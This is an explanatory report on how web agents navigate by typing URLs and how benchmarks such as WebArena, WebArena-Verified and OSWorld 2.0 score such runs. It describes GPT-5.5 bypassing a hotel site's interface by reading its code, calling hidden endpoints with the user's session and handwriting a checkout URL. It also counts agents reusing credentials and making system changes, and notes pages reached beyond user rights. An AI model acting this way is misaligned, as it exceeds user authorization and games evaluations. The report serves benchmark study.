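Silent failures like these may help explain why made-up filter URLs with several parameters are SuperBrowser's main navigation failure, though RunAgent AI gives no counts. A server that ignores one incorrect parameter can still apply the others. The agent then gets a partly correct list, which is harder to recognise as wrong than an empty page. If it doesn't notice the error, it can confidently report results that don't meet all the user's criteria.

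### Catching the mistake

SuperBrowser's main remedy is to check the page again after each successful load. The system discards the numbered boxes from the previous page and starts a new pass of the vision model, so the Worker's next action depends on what actually loaded. This is how the two Workers in the rabbit task discovered that they were on the wrong page.

Several other checks limit the damage from a bad URL:

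- If the server returns an error or a page that blocks bots, the system stops the Worker from trying to use that page.
- If a URL has just led to a bot check, the system refuses to load it again straight away.
- If the Worker navigates to a page it has already visited, the system flags this so that it repairs the current page instead of starting over.
- The system records failed addresses and their causes as dead ends, which should help prevent loops like the one on the WebArena shop.

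SuperBrowser also keeps navigation within the target site, apart from a short list of supporting domains.

None of these checks can confirm that a filter worked. For that, the paper recommends learning the site's URL pattern from an earlier interaction with the page before writing a URL. The agent then edits a URL the site produced instead of guessing one. This saves less, because the agent has to click through at least one filter first. It makes most sense when the agent needs several similar lists, such as the same search in five cities, because the clicks for the first city show the pattern for the other four.

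The agent should still check the result. Many web pages make this easier than an API does, because they display the active filters and the number of matches. If the page doesn't show these, the agent can load the same list without the filter, a comparison that Li and colleagues recommend for empty results. If the filtered list is empty and the unfiltered one isn't, either nothing matches or the value is wrong. If both lists are the same, the server may have ignored the filter.

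That second result is ambiguous, because a working filter also changes nothing when every record satisfies it. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of the 135 parameters they probed because even a valid value made no visible difference. An agent could try a value that should match only a few records and see whether the list shrinks.

An agent can check a doubtful path in a similar way. Zhang compared pages with the response to a second random path on the same site. If an agent's guessed address and a meaningless one both return the same page, the guessed page probably doesn't exist. Each of these tests takes an extra page load or two, which is still much less work than a dozen clicks.

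### How often agents use `goto`

Published counts disagree widely:

| Agent and tasks | Count by | `goto` as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| SteP, on WebArena | Mo and colleagues | 0.64% |
| AgentOccam-J, on WebArena | Mo and colleagues | 1.22% |
| WebArena's baseline agent | Mo and colleagues | 1.69% |
| Three agents using Qwen-2.5 72B, on WebArena | Mo and colleagues | 3.22–4.93% |
| WebArena's baseline agent using GPT-4 Turbo | Yang and colleagues | 12.1% |
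| An agent on 1,756 enterprise tasks | *EntWorld* | 0.1% |

The first four rows come from *Navigating the Infinite Dynamic Web Space* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026). To measure how often agents retrace their steps, they counted both `goto` and the browser's back button as backtracking. This makes sense when an agent returns to the homepage after a wrong turn, but not when it types the address of a filtered list it has never opened. In their prompt, they instruct a supervising model to suggest that the agent "go back or goto a new path", which covers both uses. Their percentages therefore measure how often agents loaded an address, and can't show how often they constructed one.

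AgentOccam-J's 1.22% is also odd because Yang and colleagues removed `goto` from AgentOccam's actions, and AgentOccam-J is the same agent with a second model that judges its candidate actions. The 1.22% may come from a separate `go_home` command, which takes the agent to the homepage.

The figures for WebArena's baseline agent differ by a factor of seven. Yang and colleagues counted 511 uses of `goto` among 4,219 actions over the 812 tasks, which is about 12% of actions, or 0.6 uses per task. They left out the `stop` action, but including it would only lower the share to about 10%. The choice of model probably accounts for some of the gap. On a subset of 190 tasks, their counts give a share of 13.3% with GPT-4 Turbo and 4.8% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the same agent design.

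Although agents often used `goto`, Yang and colleagues removed it because they found that agents were poor at remembering which URL led to which content. On the 190-task subset, a shorter list of actions raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 14.2% to 25.8%. But they also removed several other actions, including hovering and switching tabs, and added a few, so removing `goto` may have contributed little to the improvement.

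These WebArena counts describe agents from 2024 or agents running on models of that period. *EntWorld* (2026) provides a newer count from a benchmark of business software. Its agent used `goto` 16 times in 11,572 actions, and so in at most 16 of the 1,756 tasks. Instructions may also affect how often agents go directly to a URL. When *BrowserArena* (2025) gave agents 100 trivia questions on the live web, they mostly searched Google, as their instructions suggested, although they could have gone directly to the relevant Wikipedia page.

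The share of actions that load a URL directly is also a poor measure of how much an agent relies on URLs. If the 27-call rabbit run contained one direct load, that load was under 4% of its calls but may have replaced a dozen clicks.

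## How do WebArena's checkers score a page reached by URL?

WebArena's original checkers score only the outcome of a run, so an agent that types the right URL passes just like one that clicks its way there. Zhou and colleagues chose this deliberately. Many earlier benchmarks instead compared an agent's actions with a reference sequence, which fails any agent that finds a different working route.

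There are three types of check. *WebChoreArena*, which reuses them, gives their names in the code:

| Check | What it examines | Example from WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| `string_match` | The agent's answer in words | The customer with the most cancellations is "Samantha Jones" |
| `url_match` | The address of the page where the agent stops | The list of merge requests assigned to byteblaze |
| `program_html` | Content that a small program fetches from the site | A new forum post contains "a car in NYC" |

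WebArena's checkers compare text in three ways. The strictest requires identical text, a looser one requires the answer to contain certain words, and the loosest uses a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, so "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" both count.

A program check fetches the relevant content through a database query, the site's own API or a line of JavaScript, then looks for required words in it. For example, one task is to ask on the forum whether a car is necessary in New York. The program finds the URL of the latest post, checks that it contains `/f/nyc`, opens the post and looks for the required words, so loading the submission form by URL isn't enough to pass.

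The URL check passes when the agent's final address equals a reference address. It is the only check that direct navigation alone can satisfy. A task can combine several checks, and the agent must then pass all of them (*Secure-CUA*, 2026). Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of the 812 tasks depend on a URL match, but these tasks can be counted because the public task file lists each task's check types under `eval_types`.

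### The merge-request rule

For "Checkout merge requests assigned to me", Zhou and colleagues print this rule:

`url=locate_current_url(s)`
`exact_match(URL, "gitlab.com/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze")`

Here `s` is the series of states that the browser and site went through during the run. The single `goto` from the earlier example satisfies the rule. The address it loads becomes the browser's current URL, and once the agent issues `stop`, the checker compares that URL with the reference and awards the point. The menu route ends at the same URL, so it passes too. (The printed reference leaves out `/dashboard`, which is part of the real address. Taken literally, the rule would fail both agents, so the researchers presumably shortened the address for their table.)

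The mathematical definition of the scoring has room for a rule about the route. Zhou and colleagues define the general reward as

$$r(\mathbf{a}_1^T, \mathbf{s}_1^T)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_1^T$ is the sequence of actions over the $T$ steps of the run and $\mathbf{s}_1^T$ is the sequence of states. But the function they use for navigation tasks is $r_{\text{prog}}(\mathbf{s})$, which takes only the states. A checker could still use those states to require that the agent passed through a particular page. The merge-request rule uses only the last address.

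This also lets some agents pass by accident. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0 rc.1* release notes for WebArena-Verified describe an agent that reaches the right page, doesn't detect that the task is complete, and runs out of steps there. The original check passes it. An agent that mistakes a navigation task for a request for information can also pass, because the page it opens to look for an answer may be the page the task required.

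### Correct pages that fail

The opposite error arises because several URLs can open the same list. Suppose a task's reference URL is `/-/issues?label_name[]=bug&state=opened`, which lists a project's open issues with the label "bug". The table compares three possible matching rules on six illustrative query strings an agent might end up with.

| Agent's query string | Right list? | Whole address must be identical | Address must contain the reference | Path and reference parameters must be present |
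|---|---|---|---|---|
| `label_name[]=bug&state=opened` | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `state=opened&label_name[]=bug` | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| `label_name%5B%5D=bug&state=opened` | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| `label_name[]=bug&state=opened&sort=updated_desc` | Yes, in another order | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `label_name[]=bug` | Yes, because GitLab shows open issues by default | Fail | Fail | Fail |
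| `label_name[]=bug&state=opened&author_username=byteblaze` | No, only byteblaze's issues | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The strictest rule rejects four correct pages. The most lenient one rejects only one of them, but it also accepts a list with an extra filter that removes most of the issues.

Descriptions of WebArena's actual rule differ. Zhou and colleagues describe an exact match. *Secure-CUA* describes a comparison with "the required path and query parameters", which is closest to the last column. ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, a documentation page for WebArena-Verified, describes the original benchmark's matching in general as substring matching, which is closer to the fourth column. The released code may have changed since the paper, or may treat the path and the parameters differently. Judging whether a particular failure was fair therefore requires the version of the checker as well as the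 agent's final URL.

It isn't obvious which agents a strict rule hurts more. An agent that composes a URL may put the parameters in an order the site never uses. But an agent that works through the filter menus can pick up extra parameters, such as the `sort` and `state` settings in the GitLab dashboard URL discussed earlier, and could then fail a check that a short typed URL would pass.

Partial credit is another option. *AgentBoard* (2024), which measures how far agents get with a task, scores a URL's domain, path and parameters separately. For the parameters it uses the F1 score,

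$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the agent's parameters that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's parameters that the agent's URL contains. Order makes no difference, so the reordered query string in the table scores 1. With the extra `sort`, $P$ is 2/3 and $R$ is 1, which gives 0.8. But the query string with the extra author filter also scores 0.8, although it shows the wrong list. A formula that only counts matching parameters can't tell a harmless addition from a harmful one.

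A reference URL can also be wrong, like the one with the `created_asc` value, which put the oldest issues first in a task about the most recent ones. A better matching rule doesn't help, because the checker still fails an agent that works out the correct URL and passes one that makes the task author's mistake.

A URL match only makes sense for an agent that uses a browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, a system that turns each task into a Python program that reads and changes the site's data through its API. Such a program could list byteblaze's merge requests correctly without loading the page that the checker expects. To test Baya, the researchers adapted WebArena's checks to score outcomes instead of browser activity. They also excluded tasks that were too vague or unsuitable for this scoring, which left 581 tasks.

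### How often the checkers reject a correct run

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed failed runs by hand. The runs came from an agent using GPT-5.5 in four set-ups on WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 WebArena tasks. In each set-up, they found 9 to 14 runs that had done what the user asked but failed the automatic check. Counting these runs as successes raises the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and they make up 15.5% to 24.6% of the corrected successes.

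The errors can also distort comparisons between set-ups. In one pair, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps lowered the automatic score from 49 tasks to 43. After the reviewers corrected the scores, the two set-ups passed 58 and 57 tasks, so most of the apparent decline came from the checker's errors.

Common causes were strict answer formats, changes to the site that the checker missed, and agents that got a valid result but ended the run with the wrong kind of action. Gan and colleagues don't count mismatched URLs separately, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the problem comes from URL matches. They also reviewed only failures, so they would have missed any agents that passed by stopping on the right page by accident. The corrected scores could therefore still be too high.

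Other research also points to undercounting. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which tests automatic judges of web agents, found that rule-based checkers tend to report too few successes. *WebNavigator*, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to inspect its agent's failures, attributed 19.8% of them (7.3% of all WebArena tasks) to faulty or ambiguous reference answers and unexpected site behavior.

### WebArena-Verified

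ServiceNow released WebArena-Verified in December 2025 to fix problems like these. It keeps WebArena's sites and all 812 tasks, but El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues reviewed every task, reference answer and checker by hand. ServiceNow reports about 11% fewer false negatives (correct runs that the checker marks as failures) on the one baseline agent they tested.

The agent now has to reach the page and also return a structured response that gives the task type (retrieving information, changing something or navigating) and says whether the agent succeeded. If it didn't, the agent includes an error code, such as the one for a page it has no permission to see. This removes the accidental passes described above, because an agent that runs out of steps on the right page never reports success, and one that misreads the task reports the wrong type.

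The other main change is that the checker uses the record of network traffic mentioned earlier, which the test software saves as an HTTP Archive (HAR) file. Testers can score this file later without running the site, and if somebody finds a wrong reference address, they can correct it and rescore old runs.

Every task has exactly one check on the response and zero or more checks on the traffic. In ServiceNow's tutorial *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the task "Get the monthly count of successful orders 01/2023-05/2023" produces a result for the response check only. An agent could fill in the report form or load a report with the dates already in the URL, and it would get the same score as long as it returned the right five numbers.

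For navigation tasks, a traffic check replaces the old URL match. ServiceNow documents these settings, among others:

| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `url_match_mode` | `exact` | Requires the whole address, only its beginning, or a text pattern |
| `query_params` | None | Lists required parameter names and values |
| `ignored_query_params` | None | Drops named parameters before the comparison |
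| `ignored_query_params_patterns` | None | Drops parameters whose names fit a pattern, such as those that start with "sorting" |
| `decode_base64_query` | Off | Decodes base64 segments in the path, such as Magento's filters |
| `response_status` | 200 | Requires this status code from the server |
| `http_method` | `GET` | Requires this type of request |
| `event_type` | Any | Separates page loads from submitted changes |
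| `headers` | None | Requires particular request headers |
| `last_event_only` | On | Checks only the last matching request |

These settings handle most of the cases in the earlier table. The checker stores each parameter as a name with a list of values, so the order of parameters shouldn't matter, and it converts values to a standard form before comparing them. A task author can add `sort` to the list of ignored parameters so that a page with a different sort order passes. The extra `author_username` filter should still fail, because there would be little point in ignoring specific parameters if the comparison already overlooked extra ones.

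The address without `state=opened` is still hard to handle. The task's author could accept it by ignoring `state`, but then `state=closed`, which shows the wrong issues, would also pass. So the author has to judge which differences matter on each page.

Checking the status code catches cases where the browser displays the expected URL but the server reports an error, which the old URL match would miss. It doesn't catch wrong pages that load with status 200. ServiceNow acknowledges that traffic checks also can't confirm that particular text appears on a page or inspect anything that exists only in the page's own code.

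Other researchers now use the new checks. *Web$hell* (2026), which describes a single interface for agents to use the web, evaluates its system on 789 of the tasks. It leaves out the other 23 because the Wikipedia data they need could not be downloaded.

### "Open my todos page"

The tutorial also works through task 44, "Open my todos page", with a person in place of the agent. The browser opens a local copy of GitLab at `http://localhost:8012` and logs in automatically. The person clicks "To-Do List" in the left sidebar, closes the browser and fills in the response, entering `NAVIGATE` as the task type and `SUCCESS` as the status.

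An agent could instead issue `goto [http://localhost:8012/dashboard/todos]` and return the same response. The records of the two page loads would look something like this:

| Field in the record | After the click | After `goto` |
|---|---|---|
| URL | `http://localhost:8012/dashboard/todos` | `http://localhost:8012/dashboard/todos` |
| Method | GET | GET |
| Status | 200 | 200 |
| Event type | Navigation | Navigation |
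| Referer | `http://localhost:8012/` | None |

ServiceNow describes two checks for this task. One covers the response, and the other confirms that the browser went to `/dashboard/todos`. Both runs satisfy both checks, so the `goto` run passes unless the task's full configuration also includes a condition on the last row of the table. (The task isn't in ServiceNow's hard subset of 258 tasks, because it needs only basic navigation.)

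Whether a test should accept the `goto` run depends on what the test is meant to measure. The checker can at least distinguish the two runs, unlike the original URL match.

### The Referer condition

The Referer header is a field in a web request that identifies the page the request came from. Browsers normally include it when a user clicks a link and omit it when a user types an address, because the request then didn't come from a page.

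ServiceNow gives the example of a check on a shop's `/checkout` page that requires a Referer of `/cart`. For an agent that clicks, the check works like this:

1. The agent opens the cart and clicks the checkout link.
2. The browser requests `/checkout` and adds a Referer header with the cart's address.
3. The recording software saves the request with its headers.
4. After the run, the checker searches the record for a request with the expected URL and headers.
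5. It takes the last match and tests its method and status.

If the agent types the checkout URL, the browser requests the same page without the header. The search at step 4 finds no match, so the agent fails even though the page loaded correctly.

ServiceNow's longer example of the condition doesn't work as printed. The expected Referer for a product page is `http://shop.test/search`, but the example lists three page loads without a Referer and still gives the result as a pass. Even with the header filled in, a click from the search results would normally send `http://shop.test/search?q=item`, which doesn't exactly match the expected value. ServiceNow probably simplified the example, but a task author who copied it could fail agents that clicked the right link.

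The condition is also hard to write for pages that users can reach from more than one place. GitLab's sidebar appears on many pages, so a check for the to-do list that required the homepage as Referer would fail an agent that clicked the same link from a project page.

Some legitimate clicks send no Referer. A site can set a referrer policy, which controls how much of the previous address browsers reveal, and an individual link can have its own setting. Under the strictest policy, a clicked link looks the same in the record as a typed address. Other policies reduce the header to the host, so the click would fail a check that expects a full path.

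Software can also supply the header without a click. Playwright, a common tool for controlling browsers, lets a developer set a Referer when loading a URL. WebArena's `goto` takes only an address, but developers who build their own agents can write a command that also sets the Referer. An agent that can run scripts may not need such a command, because it can make the current page open a constructed URL, and the browser will normally send the current page as the Referer, as it would for a link.

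A larger gap is that, by default, the check examines only the last matching request. In the checkout example, an agent could type the cart's address, click the link and pass without using any of the menus between the homepage and the cart, because the condition on the final page tests only the last click.

In ServiceNow's sample check for Magento's order list, the Referer identifies the page the agent had open but not how the agent got there. The check requires `/sales/order/` as the Referer of the background request that fills the table. The page's own script sends that request, so an agent that typed `/sales/order/` into the address bar would also satisfy the condition.

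ServiceNow's two descriptions of `last_event_only` also differ. In one guide, the checker matches the most recent event, while on the reference page it searches for events with the right URL and headers and then examines the last of those. An agent that opens the right page and then moves on would fail if the checker used only the most recent page load, but pass if it used the last match. With the second method, an agent that clicked the link and later typed the same address would also pass, because the search would skip the request without a Referer.

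ServiceNow presents the Referer condition as an option and doesn't say how many tasks use it. The released dataset, `webarena-verified.json`, lists every task's settings, so searching the required headers for `referer` would give the number. Each match would still need checking, because a condition like the one on the order list doesn't prevent direct navigation. Without that count, a pass on WebArena-Verified is not evidence that the agent reached the page by clicking.

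## When does a direct URL skip what the task was meant to test?

WebArena-Verified can often distinguish a typed address from a clicked link, but someone still has to decide whether an agent that types the address should fail the task. This is a question of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating on an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". Its examples include models that searched the internet for walkthroughs of security challenges and models that disabled checks to pass a programming test. The purpose of WebArena's navigation tasks is much less clear than the purpose of those tests. The original WebArena paper contains some evidence that a direct URL skips what the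 navigation tasks were meant to test, and some evidence that it does not.

### The case for allowing it

Zhou and colleagues say that, to make the comparison fair, the prompt that offers agents `goto` is largely identical to the guidelines they gave their human annotators. The students who scored 78.24% were therefore probably free to type addresses too. Barring agents from doing so would hold them to a stricter rule than the people they are compared with.

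Banning typed URLs would also bring back some of the path-matching that Zhou and colleagues tried to eliminate by scoring outcomes.

People bookmark list pages and edit URLs themselves, and someone who asks an assistant for a list of merge requests rarely cares which menu the assistant used to find it.

Some benchmarks treat shortcuts as a skill. *MAS-Bench* (2025), which tests agents that operate phones, scores how well an agent chooses between working through an app's screens and calling a shortcut. It also tests whether agents can create useful shortcuts, by giving those shortcuts to a standard agent and measuring how well it performs. On a benchmark like this, an agent that worked out a URL pattern and reused it would be showing the skill under test.

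*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) argues more broadly that a graphical interface and a text API are two ways of operating the same software. It compared them on tasks from four competitions, with the same model, inputs and operations. The scores were within four points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the graphical interface did better in two of the four competitions. If the interface hardly changes how much an agent gets done, a benchmark that measures task completion has little reason to restrict which one the agent uses.

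### The case against it

A typed address uses neither the links nor the search functions that Zhou and colleagues mention in their definition of site navigation.

WebArena asked the annotators who wrote its tasks for ones that take more than one or two actions. It suggests "post a greeting message on science subreddit" (a subreddit is a forum on Reddit) instead of "click the science subreddit". But when one `goto` completes the merge-request task, the pass may show only that the model remembers how GitLab's URLs are structured, which would not help it use a company's internal software that it has never seen.

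The same guidance can also support using `goto`. By preferring a task that names an outcome to one that names a click, Zhou and colleagues were steering annotators towards saying what they wanted and leaving the route open. An annotator thinking only of menus may have underestimated how short the route could be. In that case the task is too easy for its category, but the agent hasn't done anything wrong.

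In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found a clearer problem in SteP, then the top agent on WebArena's leaderboard. SteP passed 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next-best agent. Its developers had written policies for specific kinds of task in the benchmark. For tasks involving a forum user's profile, the policy added `/user/` and the username to the site's base URL. The agent didn't have to discover or remember this pattern because a developer had supplied it.

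Kapoor and colleagues call the policy brittle, since it stops working if the site changes its URLs. WebArena can't expose this weakness because its sites never change. They argue that anyone choosing an agent for real work would misread the 35.8%, but they don't fault SteP's developers, who set out to build reusable policies for tasks they knew in advance. They put the responsibility on benchmark designers, because designing out shortcuts is much easier than checking every agent for them. Of the 17 agent benchmarks they surveyed, only five held back suitable test material or planned to.

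It is hard to say how much of SteP's lead came from URLs. The profile address is only one example of its hard-coded policies, and Mo and colleagues found that `goto` made up 0.64% of its actions.

Web search is a different shortcut, and a benchmark's scores can depend heavily on whether its tasks allow it. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple agent that searches Google, opens a result and looks for the answer without operating the website any further. It passed 51% of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager, a live-site benchmark on which developers were reporting scores near 90%. On the researchers' replacement benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, it passed 22% of a similar sample and only about 3% of the hard tasks. When they tested full agents on Online-Mind2Web, they started each one at a given URL and told it not to use Google, to isolate navigation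 skill.

Xue and colleagues also found that OpenAI's Operator, the best agent they tested, made 57.7% of its errors on filters and sorting. An agent that sets the filters in a URL skips the controls where these errors happen. This wouldn't prevent all of them, because Operator often overlooked a condition or applied the wrong range, and an agent can make either mistake in a query string.

Desktop benchmarks raise the same doubt about what a score measures. *WeaveBench* (2026) reports a rerun of OSWorld, a benchmark of short tasks in ordinary desktop programs, with an agent that never saw the screen and worked only through commands and code. It scored 79.1%, while an agent using the same model with screenshots, mouse and keyboard scored 77.3%. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, and that agents can do a further 30% by using commands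 and scripts in place of the graphical interface. It concludes that the scores are a weaker measure of an agent's ability to use that interface.

Near-equal scores like these can be taken to mean that the route hardly matters for getting the work done, and also that the test can't show whether an agent can use a screen. Totals can also match when an agent passes one set of tasks through the screen and a different set through code. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) kept goals, starting states and final checks the same and changed only the interface. It concludes that agents then "receive different representations of what can be done", so the interface is part of the problem the agent has to solve.

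### A hotel booking in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes an agent that did much more than type a familiar address. The benchmark, the successor to OSWorld, has 108 long tasks on desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

As in WebArena, scoring is based on the final state. After each run, the evaluator compares the state of the sites and files with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. The researchers let the agent meet these in any order to accept different valid solutions. They also audited the tasks for ways to earn credit without satisfying the request, such as through files, APIs or browser storage.

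But *OSWORLD 2.0* also calls operating a graphical interface "the central object of evaluation", and says agents use its websites only through the browser-facing interface, as a normal user would. Agents could also run code, and GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, APIs or files in 77 of the 108 tasks and mainly on the graphical interface in 5. So OSWorld 2.0, like WebArena, has a mismatch between the skill its designers describe and the actions they allow.

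In Task 052, a user going to Paris with their husband asks the agent to open the booking page for the hotel Le Meurice on TravelHub, a stand-in for Booking.com, and select the Deluxe Suite. Through the visible interface, the agent would find the hotel, open its page, choose the room and stop at the checkout, where the user will enter the personal details. This is hard because a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the results page, and its close button has moved by the time an agent has studied a screenshot and clicked. The task is one of six on "streaming interaction", where the screen changes between an agent's observation and its action.

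GPT-5.5 had repeated trouble with the pop-up and with buttons that didn't respond. It then left the visible route in stages:

1. At step 53, with the hotel's "Check availability" button on the screen, it was reading the program code that the site had sent to the browser.
2. By step 102, it had found hidden endpoints in that code. These are addresses that the site's own scripts use to send requests to the server.
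3. At step 135, it sent a request straight to the endpoint that opens the checkout. The request named the hotel and the room and used the browser's logged-in session.
4. At step 138, it was on a checkout page whose URL it had written by hand, with query parameters for the hotel, room, dates, guests and price. It checked the price details and stopped.

The page showed the right hotel and the right room, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.0, the maximum.

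Only the last of these steps is direct navigation. The request at step 135 was a POST, which an agent can't send by typing an ordinary address. The whole run is a UI bypass, meaning the agent completed the task by means other than the visible controls the site offers for it. XLANG Lab doesn't say whether the POST request or the handwritten URL produced the state that earned the score.

XLANG Lab treats the run as a safety failure. It reads the site's controls as a boundary set by the user, which the agent crossed by using the logged-in browser to call internal endpoints. A safer agent would have used only the visible controls, asked for help, or stopped and explained what was blocking it.

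Part of this is debatable, because the user reserved only the personal details and GPT-5.5 left those alone. The objection to the internal requests is stronger, because someone who asks an assistant to pick a room hasn't clearly agreed to let it send requests it wrote itself from their account.

The run is also a poor measurement, whether or not it was safe. Task 052 was meant to test whether an agent can handle a moving pop-up, but GPT-5.5 got full marks by bypassing the site's controls. Claude Opus 4.7 handled the pop-up and went on to the checkout, so the obstacle could be overcome.

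When XLANG Lab's researchers reviewed whether a run had faced its intended difficulty, they marked the difficulty as handled, blocked or untested, and "untested" includes shortcuts past it. They gave that label to GPT-5.5's success on a browser game, which it won with a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. The game is one of the six streaming tasks. GPT-5.5 completed three of them, the most of the five models compared, but two of those successes appear to have avoided the timing problem. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that GPT-5.5 was the best at handling moving screens.

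The researchers also counted such behaviour in all 216 runs by the two models:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 (108 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.7 (108 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Making system-level changes to the environment | 6 | 35 |
| Forcing applications to close | 11 | 12 |
| Modifying internal state directly | 6 | 1 |
| Getting around the interface through hidden APIs | 6 | 3 |
| Reusing session credentials to take actions | 7 | 5 |
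| Tasks with at least one of these | 27 | 45 |

XLANG Lab's statement that agents bypassed visible interfaces in about 33% of tasks comes from the last row, which adds up to 72 runs. Most of those runs have little to do with websites. Hidden APIs account for 9 runs, about 4%, and reused credentials for 12, though one run can appear in both rows. No row counts constructed URLs, so the 33% doesn't measure how often agents type addresses.

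### Three tests

The merge-request run and the hotel run both end on a correct-looking page at an address the agent wrote. Three questions help to separate them:

- Does the instruction ask for a result or a route?
- Which ability does the benchmark claim to measure?
- Did the site compute the facts in the address, or did the agent supply them?

Most WebArena instructions specify only a result, such as "Checkout merge requests assigned to me", so the agent can choose how to find the list. If the user had written "use the filter menu to find my merge requests", perhaps to learn where the menu is, an agent that typed the URL would have disobeyed. Many instructions fall between these two cases. "Select the Deluxe Suite" describes a step, but most people who said it would mainly want to end up with the right suite.

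The ability a task is meant to test depends on the benchmark as a whole, so the wording of one task can't settle it. *WebPageBench* (2026), for example, clearly tests how agents handle controls. It presents the same task with the same success condition twice, once with a pop-up calendar and once with a plain date field, so that any difference in the success rate comes from the control. An agent that put the date in the URL would do equally well on both versions, and its results would reveal nothing about either control. WebArena is harder to judge because Zhou and colleagues claim to measure success on realistic web tasks in general, but describe one category in terms of links and search. Kapoor and colleagues found the same vagueness in their survey and often had to guess how general an ability a benchmark was meant to test.

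When an agent writes its own URL, the accuracy of the resulting page depends on whether the site looks up the facts in its own data or copies them from the query string. On the merge-request page, the query string holds a username and the server finds the matching requests. If a colleague assigns byteblaze another one, the same URL shows a longer list. But if a checkout page copies the room and price from the query string, those details are only as accurate as the URL the agent wrote. A careful developer would have the server look the price up again. XLANG Lab doesn't say whether TravelHub does this, but anyone with the test site could find out by loading the page with a wrong price in the URL and seeing whether the page shows it.

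| Case | Result or route? | Claimed ability | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge-request list | Result, so a URL is fine | Fine for web tasks in general, not for using links and search | The site, so a URL is fine |
| Filtered search on Online-Mind2Web | Result, so a URL is fine | Navigation skill, so doubtful | The user sets the criteria and the site finds the items, so a URL is fine if the filter works |
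| Hotel checkout | Mostly a result, so arguably fine | Operating a graphical interface, so not fine | The agent wrote in the room, dates, guests and price, so not fine |

### Where the tests disagree

For the merge-request list, using a direct URL conflicts only with the claim about which ability the task tests. The user gets the right list, and GitLab's server selected the entries. The pass should therefore count toward an overall success rate, but it is weak evidence that the agent can navigate with links and menus.

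For filtered searches, the benchmark seems to require a particular route. Xue and colleagues' automatic judge is a language model that reads the agent's actions and key screenshots. Its instructions require the agent to use the site's sort function for terms such as "cheapest" or "highest-rated". An agent that types all the requirements into the search box fails, and so does one that sets a price filter of $0–$200 when the user asked for $25–$200.

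But the stated reason for requiring a filter is about the results, since a keyword search "cannot guarantee that all results meet the requirements", whereas a filter can. The judge also drops the requirement when the page already shows every available item, which would make little sense if operating the filter were the point. A URL that sets the correct price range requests the same filtering, so it serves the rule's purpose unless the server silently ignores the parameter. The judge should catch many such cases because it requires the filter to have a visible effect. It is uncertain whether the judge would accept a filter set by URL, because it also fails runs with a "missing selection" and its instructions don't mention URLs.

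Xue and colleagues wanted to isolate navigation skill, so they banned Google as an external shortcut. Their ban doesn't cover constructed URLs, which stay on the site, but these also let an agent skip the filter menus that Operator struggled with. A researcher comparing how well agents use those menus should exclude such runs, even though the user would be happy with them.

The instruction is the best argument for the agent's direct route to the checkout, but it is a weak one. The user did want the suite selected, and it appeared on the page. But the instruction gives no dates and only implies the number of guests. A booking site would normally ask for both and check that the suite was free before showing a price. GPT-5.5 instead put all of these values into the URL itself. Even if every value was right, the page is poor evidence that the hotel was offering that room on those dates at that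 price.

This problem would remain on a benchmark that allowed any route. Suppose its designers claimed only to measure whether agents can get bookings ready, and the user wanted only a result. An agent that wrote its own checkout URL could then follow the instruction and demonstrate the claimed ability, but the page could still mislead the user about the price. Conversely, if an agent puts dates in a search URL and the site then looks up which rooms are free, the availability information is sound, but the agent's ability to use a date picker hasn't been tested.

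SteP's profile address illustrates why the final URL isn't enough to judge an agent's ability. The instruction asks for a result and the site supplies the profile, so neither is a reason to object. But the address alone doesn't establish whether the agent or a developer worked out the URL pattern. Noticing the pattern on the site is a skill that should carry over to other sites, while hard-coding it shows only that somebody studied this site.

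## When does a URL reach a page the user could not?

An agent that writes its own URLs has only the rights of the user's account. But it can still reach pages the user was never meant to see, because a site's menus often leave out pages that its server will send, and some servers don't check permissions properly.

### Four situations

Consider an employee who looks after the products in an online shop's admin panel. The account can edit products but isn't supposed to touch customer data, a division that Zhou and colleagues use to explain how permissions differ between users of one site. An agent working for this employee types a URL, and any of the following could happen (the examples are illustrations):

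| Situation | Example | What the server sends | Does the employee have a right to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current page has no link to the new one | A product on page 12 of the product list | The product | Yes |
| The menu leaves the page out, but the server sends it on request | The customer list | The customer list | Unclear, and here probably not |
| The record belongs to someone else, and the server doesn't check | A colleague's profile, after a change to the number in the URL | The profile | No |
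| The server refuses | The customer list, on a site that checks | An error or a login page | No, as far as the agent can tell |

Whenever the server sends a page, the trajectory looks much the same whether or not the employee had a right to that page. It contains a `goto`, a status code of 200 and ordinary content. The employee's right to the page depends on facts about the account and the data that may not be on the screen.

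A server usually refuses access with status code 403, but the HTTP standard also lets it return 404, the code for a missing page, to hide whether a private page exists. GitLab does this for private projects. If an agent guesses a GitLab URL and gets a 404, it may have written the wrong path or requested something its user isn't allowed to see.

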